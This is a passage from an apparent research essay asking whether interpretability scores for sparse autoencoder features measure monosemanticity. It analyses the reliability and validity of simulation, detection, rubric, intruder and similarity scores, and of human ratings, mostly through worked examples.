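# Do interpretability scores measure monosemanticity? Reliability and validity of feature ratings

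## Background: sparse features, single meanings and what a measurement needs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts that people can understand. Much of their work is on sparse features, which are patterns of internal activity that each appear on only a few inputs. A small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of these features, often tens of thousands of them. Nobody can study that many by hand, so researchers score them for interpretability, either by having people rate the texts on which a feature activates or by testing whether a language model can predict the activations from a short description. They commonly take high scores as evidence that features are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one concept.

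Designers of new SAE variants use these scores, along with other benchmarks, to argue that their variant improves on its predecessors, and later work builds on whichever variant won (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). In late 2026, sparse dictionaries are still among the foundations of current interpretability tools, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). But Anthropic, whose researchers did much of the early work, has moved away from trying to fully decompose models into interpretable components and towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

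### Why single neurons mix meanings

Neurons, the individual units whose activations a network computes layer by layer, are the obvious parts to study, but many of them respond to unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of its meanings applies.

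The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to serve several concepts.

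*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect deliberately by training very small networks to compress five synthetic input variables into two dimensions and then recover them. The variables stood for concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

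Superposition makes the concepts on the pentagon interfere with one another, but serious interference is rare when the concepts are sparse. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on the directions of its two neighbours, and at cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on those of the two far corners. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative errors, and a small negative offset removes the positive ones. The interference is worse when two concepts are present at once. If the concepts at corners 1 and 3 are present, the absent concept at corner 2, between them, registers at 0.62, while the two present concepts each register at only 0.19. But if each of the five concepts is present on a tenth of inputs, independently of the rest, 92% of inputs contain at most one of them.

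Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires on only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. The same group also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

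Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described polysemantic neurons, raises a stronger challenge in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now blames the famous vision examples on flawed architectures and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of a retrained Inception-style model are easy to interpret. This matters for the scores because the argument for expecting SAE features to have single meanings assumes superposition. If networks do not pack unrelated concepts together, that argument fails, and the case for single meanings depends more on the scores.

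### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector $x$ that a network produces at some layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, the vector $d_i$ is its direction, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. The number of features $m$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of $x$. Bricken and colleagues, for example, studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. In its original form the training loss has two terms:

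$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |f_i(x)|\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, grows with the total activation of all features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on an input.

The sparsity term is meant to make each feature stand for one concept. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations reproduce the same $x$, so reconstruction error alone does not determine which one is right. In the pentagon, a vector of length 1 that points at corner 2 could be concept 2 at strength 1, or concepts 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The sparsity term is 1 for the first combination and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the first. This approach, which draws on the mathematics of compressed sensing,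 assumes that a network uses only a few of its concepts at a time, and that the description with the smallest sparsity term is therefore the true one.

The bet can fail in the same pentagon. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the sparsest description is concept 2 alone at strength 0.62, even though concept 2 is absent from the input. The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to combine concepts that always occur together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that an SAE can merge two features that fire on the same inputs at the same strength, which leaves the reconstruction identical and lowers the penalty. For two perpendicular directions active at strength 1, merging cuts the sparsity term from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from two to one.

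The loss has no term for meaning. Accordingly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of a known underlying structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers need interpretability scores because a low loss does not show whether the features mean anything.

Most SAE variants differ in the rule that keeps few features active. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of activations in the loss above, also shrinks the activations that remain. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest activations on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use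 more features than a simple one. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages the innermost features to stay general. Designers combine this nesting with one of the other rules.

### What counts as one concept

Zhang and Wang call a feature monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept rather than on several unrelated patterns. The number of concepts a feature responds to depends on which concepts are listed and how finely the list divides them. For example, a feature that activates only on French legal text responds to one concept if the list has an entry for French legal text, but to a combination of two if the list has separate entries for the French language and for legal text. If the list distinguishes French statutes, contracts and court rulings, the same activations cover three concepts.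 Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

This problem arises in real dictionaries when their size changes. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, one firing mainly on letters in base64 strings, another on digits, and a third on strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features there were many more. It is therefore unclear whether the original feature was monosemantic. Most people would have said it was before seeing the larger dictionaries, and few would have thought of "base64 that encodes ordinary text" as a concept.

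A unit can also seem to have one meaning or several depending on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in response to two unrelated inputs, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, so they appeared far less often to mix meanings than in older work on inputs.

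Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is labelled as having a single meaning can depend on choices about what constitutes a single concept. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, but adds that the figure depends on what one views as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together.

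Monosemanticity is still a meaningful notion. A feature that mixes very different things, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, is polysemantic on any sensible list of meanings, however coarse. But a claim that features from one SAE are slightly more monosemantic than features from another is less secure, because a finer or coarser list could reverse the order. Monosemanticity is also a matter of degree. One of the showcase features in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens (words or word fragments) on which the feature is active. The feature is very specific, yet almost a fifth of its activations fall on other tokens.

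### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests have long worked with properties that nobody can observe directly, and their vocabulary suits interpretability scores well. The construct is the property that a reading is meant to measure, such as body weight for a bathroom scale. Reliability is the extent to which the reading repeats when only irrelevant conditions change, as when the same person steps off the scale and on again. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports taking the reading as a measure of the construct. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation of the reading, and the same scale can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

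The irrelevant conditions for an interpretability score include the random draw of text examples. If the score is supposed to describe the feature itself, they also include the choice of language model that writes or tests the feature's description. Later studies express the result as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features.

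Suppose that readings on a bad scale scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 3 kg. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 kg, so two readings cannot show whether one person has lost 1 kg. A clinic that weighs 900 people before and after a diet can still detect an average loss of 1 kg, because the standard error of the average difference is only 0.14 kg. The same applies to feature scores. If a feature scores 0.8 with one draw of examples and 0.5 with the next, any claim that it has a single meaning, or is cleaner than its neighbour, depends on which draw the researcher used. The average over a thousand features may hardly change between draws. Scores that are useless for judging one feature can therefore still support comparisons between whole dictionaries, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. An unusually good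 training run can raise the scores of every feature in a dictionary together, and averaging over features does not remove that shared effect.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A scale whose readings repeat to within 100 grams is still a poor measure of body fat, since a muscular rower and an unfit office worker can weigh the same. Chanin makes the same point about SAE benchmarks, arguing that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would pass any test of repeatability.

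Zhang and Wang describe how this could happen to an interpretability score. A feature might activate on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens, while its description mentions only Socrates. A language model has to predict from the description whether the feature fires on randomly chosen tokens. About 99% of 100-token samples will contain neither trigger, and on those the model predicts "does not fire" for every token and is always right. The score is perfect and almost perfectly repeatable, even though the feature has two unrelated meanings.

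Anyone can check a bathroom scale by putting a known weight on it. Measurements of a language model's features can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the model's true features. Researchers can build synthetic models whose true features they choose, as Chanin did to test several SAE benchmarks. But that test had to leave out the automated interpretability score, which requires concepts that can be expressed in ordinary language, because the synthetic features didn't correspond to any.

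## What each score computes and which property that is

Researchers score a feature by collecting inputs that activate it and testing whether a person or a language model can find a pattern in them. Most procedures use a written description of the pattern and check how well it predicts activations on new texts. Others ask for a grade, ask which of several texts is the odd one out, or compute how similar the activating inputs are. These procedures measure different properties, and a feature with two unrelated meanings can score very high on several of them.

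### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the first widely used automated score, simulation, in 2023. They built it for single neurons, and others later applied it to SAE features. As Zhang and Wang describe the procedure, the language model GPT-4 first acts as explainer. It reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron is most active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. GPT-4 then acts as scorer. It receives the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

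$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The score measures how well a neuron's activity is predicted on new excerpts, which are either five random ones or a mix of five random ones and five on which the neuron is very active. Perfect predictions score 1, and uninformed ones score 0 on average. Of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

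The mixed sample causes simulation to overrate descriptions that are too broad. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description just says "the word 'stop'", and one "stop" in ten follows either of those words. Over a whole corpus, the correlation would be about √0.1 ≈ 0.32. But five random excerpts of 64 tokens will rarely contain "stop", and if they don't, the broad description scores 1.

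In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no answers. A sparse feature is zero on nearly all inputs, so they reasoned that knowing when it is active captures most of its variation, and that a good description should work as a binary classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the description and several short texts, and judges whether the feature activates anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, all the texts activate the feature, and the scorer judges whether the tokens marked in them are the right ones. For a feature that represents "tight end", a position in American football, a scorer could pick the right sentence in detection merely because it is about football, but in fuzzing it has to accept a sentence in which "tight end" is marked and reject one in which only "about" is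 marked. Both tasks are much faster than simulation. EleutherAI measured about 4 seconds for five examples, against 74 for simulation.

The chance level of these two scores depends on the mix of examples. EleutherAI's version of detection uses 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random texts that do not activate it. A scorer that always answers "active" is right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups:

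$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts identified}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

Any constant answer then scores 50%. The same holds for fuzzing, where EleutherAI marks 50 texts correctly and 20 incorrectly. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) uses plain accuracy on 14 texts: ten random ones, the two with the highest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. A detection score of 0.75 is therefore halfway between chance and a perfect score on EleutherAI's scale, but barely above a constant answer in *SAEBench*.

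Procedures with the same name can involve different tasks. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared several scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They define simulation as prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask the scorer for one number per text. For detection, they report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one. Its chance level is 0.5, and it equals balanced accuracy when the scorer answers only yes or no.

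### One feature with two meanings, and one meaning that resists words

Zhang and Wang's feature that activates on "Socrates" and on "Los Angeles" can get a perfect score when the sample contains neither name. Balanced samples prevent that, but the feature can still get a perfect score if the description lists both names. Suppose a sample has ten activating texts, five for each name, and ten texts that contain neither. With the description "Socrates", an ideal scorer identifies five of the activating texts and rejects all ten others, for an accuracy of 15/20 = 75%. With the description "Socrates or Los Angeles", its accuracy is 100%, although the feature still has two unrelated meanings. Simulation scores depend on the description in the same way. If both names activate the feature equally strongly and equally often, the correlation is about √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the first description and 1 with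 the second.

The incomplete description can also score 100% if all ten activating texts happen to mention Socrates. When the two names are equally common, this happens in about one in a thousand random draws. But if Socrates accounts for 90% of the activations, it happens in 35% of draws, or 66% if the test uses only four activating texts. If the test takes only the strongest activations, and Socrates always activates the feature more strongly than the other name does, it happens every time.

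The examples given to the explainer matter in the same way. Paulo and colleagues found that the top examples often lead to concise, specific descriptions that fit those examples but miss the rest of the range, while examples from the whole range can lead to descriptions too broad to mean much. An explainer shown only texts about Socrates has no basis for mentioning Los Angeles. If the scorer is also given only texts from the top range, the test can't reveal the omission.

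Low scores are just as ambiguous, because a feature can score low either when it has a second meaning or when the explainer describes its only meaning too narrowly. Most people would probably say that EleutherAI's "stop" feature has one meaning, since "don't stop" and "won't stop" are closely related. Suppose the explainer writes "'stop' after 'don't'" and the test has five activating texts with "don't stop", five with "won't stop", and ten non-activating texts. Detection accuracy is then 75%, the same as for the Socrates feature with its incomplete description.

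Some features may have one clear role that no description of their inputs captures. EleutherAI found one in the language model Pythia that activates on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. It makes the model more likely to continue with "her", "she" or "herself". "Promotes feminine pronouns" describes the feature simply, but a scorer using that description in a detection test would have to predict from the preceding words when Pythia is about to produce such a pronoun. Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation and has a detection score of only 0.6.

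Prediction tests therefore measure describability, which I define as how well a given scorer can predict a feature's activations from a short description. Monosemanticity is about how many concepts the feature represents.

A feature can have two meanings and still be easy to describe, like the one for Socrates and Los Angeles, or have one role and be very hard to describe, like the one that promotes feminine pronouns.

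### Separating bad descriptions from bad features

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried to find out whether a poor match is the fault of the description or of the feature. They replaced the single score with four. For clarity, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on random natural ones. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text that expresses the described concept and $a_n$ the activation on one that does not, the score is

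$$G = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

The score is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they overlap completely. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the calculation leaves out the ambiguous texts, which are rated 1.

Purity uses the same ratings to test whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. The researchers sort the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and compute the average precision:

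$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of texts above threshold $j$ that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. The chance level is roughly the share of concept texts in the sample. In one large set of ratings by GPT-4o, that share was about 7.5%, excluding ambiguous texts.

The fourth score, faithfulness, concerns effects on the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors, let the model continue a text, and record the share of continuations that express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $\max(R)$ the largest share with any factor, then

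$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

A score of 0 means that no factor made the concept more common, and a score of 1 means that at least one factor produced it in every continuation.

Clarity cannot reveal the second meaning of the Socrates feature. Texts written from the description "Socrates" activate the feature and random texts almost never do, so clarity is close to 1. Purity reveals the second meaning only if it activates the feature strongly enough. For the same 20 texts as before, chance purity is about 0.25. If texts about Los Angeles and Socrates alternate down the ranking, starting with Los Angeles, purity is 0.5. If every text about Socrates ranks above every text about Los Angeles, purity is 1. It is also 1, whatever their order, if the description names both topics. Puri and colleagues explicitly accept that a feature may encode entirely unrelated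 topics, as long as the description covers them all.

The scores are more informative together than individually. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low because most sentences about belts do not activate it, so the problem is the description. For another feature, the description captures the main concept but purity is low, and Puri and colleagues conclude that the feature is polysemantic. That conclusion is less certain, since a third feature has low purity because its description is too broad. High purity with low clarity is therefore good evidence of a bad description, but low purity could result from either a bad description or a polysemantic feature.

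Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Average clarity was 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features but 0.46 for one of about 65,000, perhaps because finer concepts are harder to put into words. If so, a dictionary could become more monosemantic and score lower on clarity. Scores also depend on the explainer. Replacing the small model Llama-3.2-3B with GPT-4o raised average clarity from 0.51 to 0.61 and average purity from 0.61 to 0.73.

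### Grades from 1 to 5

For rubric scores, a language model grades each feature directly, without a prediction test. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o graded 768 features. For each one, it read the 20 texts on which the feature was most active, wrote a description, and graded the feature's monosemanticity from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for a clear and consistent one. When the researchers checked some of the features by hand, they agreed that about 10% deserved a 1, but they did not try to distinguish grades 2 to 5 because the differences were too hard to judge.

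Designers of new SAEs nevertheless report averages over the whole scale. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) averages GPT-4o's grades over 100 features per SAE. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does the same, but draws the 100 from features that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. Its average therefore leaves out the features that failed the filters, and an SAE's score is not lowered for having many of them.

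A rubric has no chance level, because the grader makes no prediction that could be wrong. However, it can penalise a second meaning directly. A grader that reads ten texts about Socrates and ten about Los Angeles can give a low grade, even though "Socrates or Los Angeles" describes them perfectly. But it can also label the pattern "proper names" and give a 5, and it will certainly find a clear pattern if all 20 top texts are about Socrates. Most rubrics also combine the quality of the feature and the quality of its description in one grade. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) grades them separately, first on how consistent the marked passages are and then on whether the description gives a single, specific account of them.

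### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description. They object to the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They require only that a person can grasp the meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from others. In their test, the evaluator reads five texts of 32 tokens and has to find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The other four texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the score is the average accuracy across all ten ranges. The activating tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has random highlights so that it doesn't stand out.

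A second meaning makes this test harder, but not impossible. Suppose Socrates and Los Angeles are equally common at every activation strength. In one draw in eight, all four texts share a meaning and the intruder is obvious. In three draws in eight, each meaning has two texts, and the intruder is the only text without a partner. In the remaining half, three texts share a meaning and the fourth seems as out of place as the intruder, so the evaluator must guess between two. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. Paulo and Belrose put scores of 80 to 100% in their highest class of interpretability, so this feature would fall just short.

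If texts about Socrates always activate the feature strongly and texts about Los Angeles always activate it weakly, accuracy can be 100%, because texts from the same tenth of the activation range then share a meaning. Paulo and Belrose have a variant that could catch this case, where all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different tenth. If the feature has a single meaning that is either present or absent, the evaluator should do no better than chance, which is 20%. For the Socrates feature, a text about Los Angeles would be easy to spot among four about Socrates.

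They also tested a faster version that replaces the evaluator with a small embedding model, a network that turns each text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors. For a new activating text with vector $q^+$, they compute how much closer it is to known activating texts $e_i^+$ than to non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right)$$

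They do the reverse for a new non-activating text and compute the area under the ROC curve from the results, where 0.5 is chance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this version underestimates how interpretable features are, because the embedding model is small and represents the whole text instead of focusing on the highlighted tokens. A low score can therefore come from a weak embedding model as well as from a feature that is hard to interpret.

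### Ranking texts by activation strength

Zhang and Wang's score, DAME, tests whether a feature's description predicts how strongly the feature activates on different texts. An explainer reads 20 texts with strong activations and writes a description of at most 15 words. The researchers divide other texts into groups with high, medium and low activation, relative to the feature's own range. Each question presents one text from each group, and the scorer uses the description to rank the three by activation strength. A feature's score is the share of its 20 questions in which the whole order is right. Three texts have 3! = 6 possible orders, so chance is 1/6, or about 17%. Zhang and Wang also sample features by dominance to compare heavily used features with the rest, but dominance is not used to compute any single feature's score.

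This design avoids samples without any activating text, and one extreme activation cannot distort the groups. But it assumes that a feature with a clear meaning activates more strongly when the meaning is more clearly present. A feature that always activates at the same strength on "Socrates" and on nothing else has one meaning, yet nobody can predict which of two mentions counts as stronger. If the low group contains texts without the name, a perfect scorer places those last and guesses the order of the rest, for a score of 50%. If all three texts contain the name, the score drops to about 17%. A feature with two meanings, which activates strongly on Socrates, weakly on Los Angeles and on nothing else, could score 100% with the description "Socrates, and more weakly Los Angeles".

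### Similarity between the inputs

For image models, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a MonoSemanticity score that uses neither descriptions nor a judge. A separate image model, the encoder, turns every image into a vector, and the score measures how similar the images are that activate the feature. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$, and $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average weighted by activation is

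$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The paper describes the score as a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that divisor, a feature active on 1% of images could not score above about 0.0001, yet the paper reports scores close to 1. The version above fits both the description and the reported scores.

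A feature that activates on random images still scores above zero, because its score is the average similarity between any two images, which depends on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average of 0.07 for the encoder DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Suppose a feature activates equally on koalas and on ice hockey, images within each group have a similarity of 0.9, and images from different groups are as similar as random pairs. About half of the pairs are mixed, so the feature scores roughly 0.49 with DINOv3 and 0.71 with CLIP. A feature that activates on random images would therefore score higher with CLIP (0.52) than the koala and hockey feature does with DINOv3 (0.49). Scores from different encoders are not comparable unless researchers correct for this baseline.

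Filus and Pokuciński propose a rival, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs no outside encoder and no labels. They describe each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its own average activation in the training data. For two images with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

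They set $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which turns the formula into the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. A feature's score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. The idea is that a feature for bird wings usually appears with features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature appears with a more varied set of other features.

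The Tversky score also has a baseline problem, because any two images that activate a feature share at least that feature. If ten features are active on each image, the lowest possible similarity is 1/19 ≈ 0.05, and if 64 are active, it is 1/127 ≈ 0.008. A sparser SAE therefore has a higher minimum similarity, whatever its features mean. Duplicates of a feature raise its score too, because they activate on the same images. Both similarity scores penalise features that represent a single concept if that concept occurs in varied surroundings. A feature for the colour red might activate on fire engines, apples and sunsets, which have little else in common.

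### What a high score is evidence of

The table gives the chance level of each score and the highest score possible for a feature that activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles, or on two equally unrelated kinds of image. The table assumes a perfect evaluator and the most favourable description and sample.

| Score | Chance level | Highest score with two meanings | Property that the score targets |
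|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | Describability of activation on each token |
| Detection | 50% if balanced | 100% | Describability of activating texts |
| Fuzzing | 50% if balanced | 100% | Describability of activating tokens |
| Purity | Share of concept texts | 1 | Purity of strong activations, given a description |
| Rubric | None | 5 | Apparent coherence of the top examples |
| Intruder test | 20% | 100% | Coherence that an evaluator can recognise |
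| DAME | 1/6 | 100% | Describability of differences in strength |
| MonoSemanticity score | Average similarity in the encoder | Depends on the encoder | Coherence in another model's embedding |
| Tversky score | Depends on sparsity | Depends on the dictionary | Coherence of the other active features |

None of these properties is monosemanticity. Every score that relies on a language model also measures that model's skill. EleutherAI found that larger scorers gave the same descriptions different detection and fuzzing scores than smaller ones did. In its fuzzing tests, the scorer mostly failed to recognise incorrectly marked texts, even though the marks were on random tokens. A low fuzzing score may therefore have little to do with the feature.

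Zhang and Wang nevertheless defend prediction tests as evidence about monosemanticity relative to a fixed list of concepts. If researchers knew which of those concepts activate a feature, they could simply count them. For real language models they don't know this, but they can check whether a description predicts activations on unseen texts better than an uninformed guess. Zhang and Wang call the difference lift:

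$$P_i(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_{e_i}(z),\, y_i(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),\, y_i(z))\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the description of feature $i$, and $y_i(z)$ is what the feature does on an unseen item $z$. The scorer's prediction from the description is $p_{e_i}(z)$, the uninformed guess is $p_0(z)$, and $s$ is the scoring rule. Detection, simulation and DAME all fit this formula, with different items and scoring rules.

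The defence has some force, because a feature that responded to dozens of unrelated things would be very hard to describe in one short sentence. A high lift therefore makes that kind of mixing unlikely. The claim can also be refuted, unlike a researcher's impression of a few top examples. But Zhang and Wang concede that lift does not establish the number of concepts, because the test neither lists them all nor counts how many activate the feature. In the balanced detection test, the same two-meaning feature gets a lift of 25 percentage points with the explanation "Socrates" and 50 with "Socrates or Los Angeles".

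The evidence would be better if each description had to name a single entry from the list of concepts. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would then be inadmissible, and the feature could not score above 75% with either name alone. DAME's 15-word limit leaves room for both names. Even with this restriction, a broad entry such as "proper names" would cover both, and the test would reveal the problem only if the non-activating texts contained other names, such as Plato or Chicago. Random texts contain few such near misses for a very specific feature. EleutherAI tried to find harder non-activating texts by taking ones that activate features with similar directions, but that method did not yet properly account for features that activate together.

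## Human ratings and how far raters agree

People rated neurons and features before language models did, and many researchers still judge automated scores against human ratings. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) describes experiments on human perception as the gold standard, and proposes an automatic substitute because such experiments are hard to scale. But human ratings can only serve as a standard if different people rate the same feature similarly, and few studies have checked whether they do.

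### Researchers as raters

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a new activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, makes the neurons of language models easier to interpret. Three of the authors did the rating. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 text excerpts in which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The sample had 660 neurons: 60 from an ordinary model and 60 from a modified one at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a control model with only part of the modification. Raters saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from.

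The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% at the four smaller model sizes, and from 33% to 42% at the largest, 50 billion parameters. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 25-point gain is convincing even at a single size, but the 9-point gain could easily be chance.

The paper gives no coefficient of agreement, but it reports that one rater found a larger effect than the other two. That rater accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the others about 40%, while all three accepted about 60% of the modified ones. The estimated gain was therefore about 40 points for the first rater and 20 for the others. Blinding keeps raters from favouring a model, but they can still apply different standards. When the raters compared notes afterwards, the stricter one seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.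 Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about the whole measure, because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly only show whether it has a single meaning when it is strongly active.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues responded to this weakness by sampling texts evenly from the whole activation range. One author, who did not know which units were SAE features and which were neurons, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units. The rubric gave up to 3 points for the rater's confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit makes more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. The median was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. A gap that large probably doesn't depend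 on who did the rating. But with only one rater, agreement can't be measured. The paper treats scores above 8 as a sign that a feature is quite interpretable, and nobody can tell whether a feature that scored 12 would have scored 7 with another rater.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

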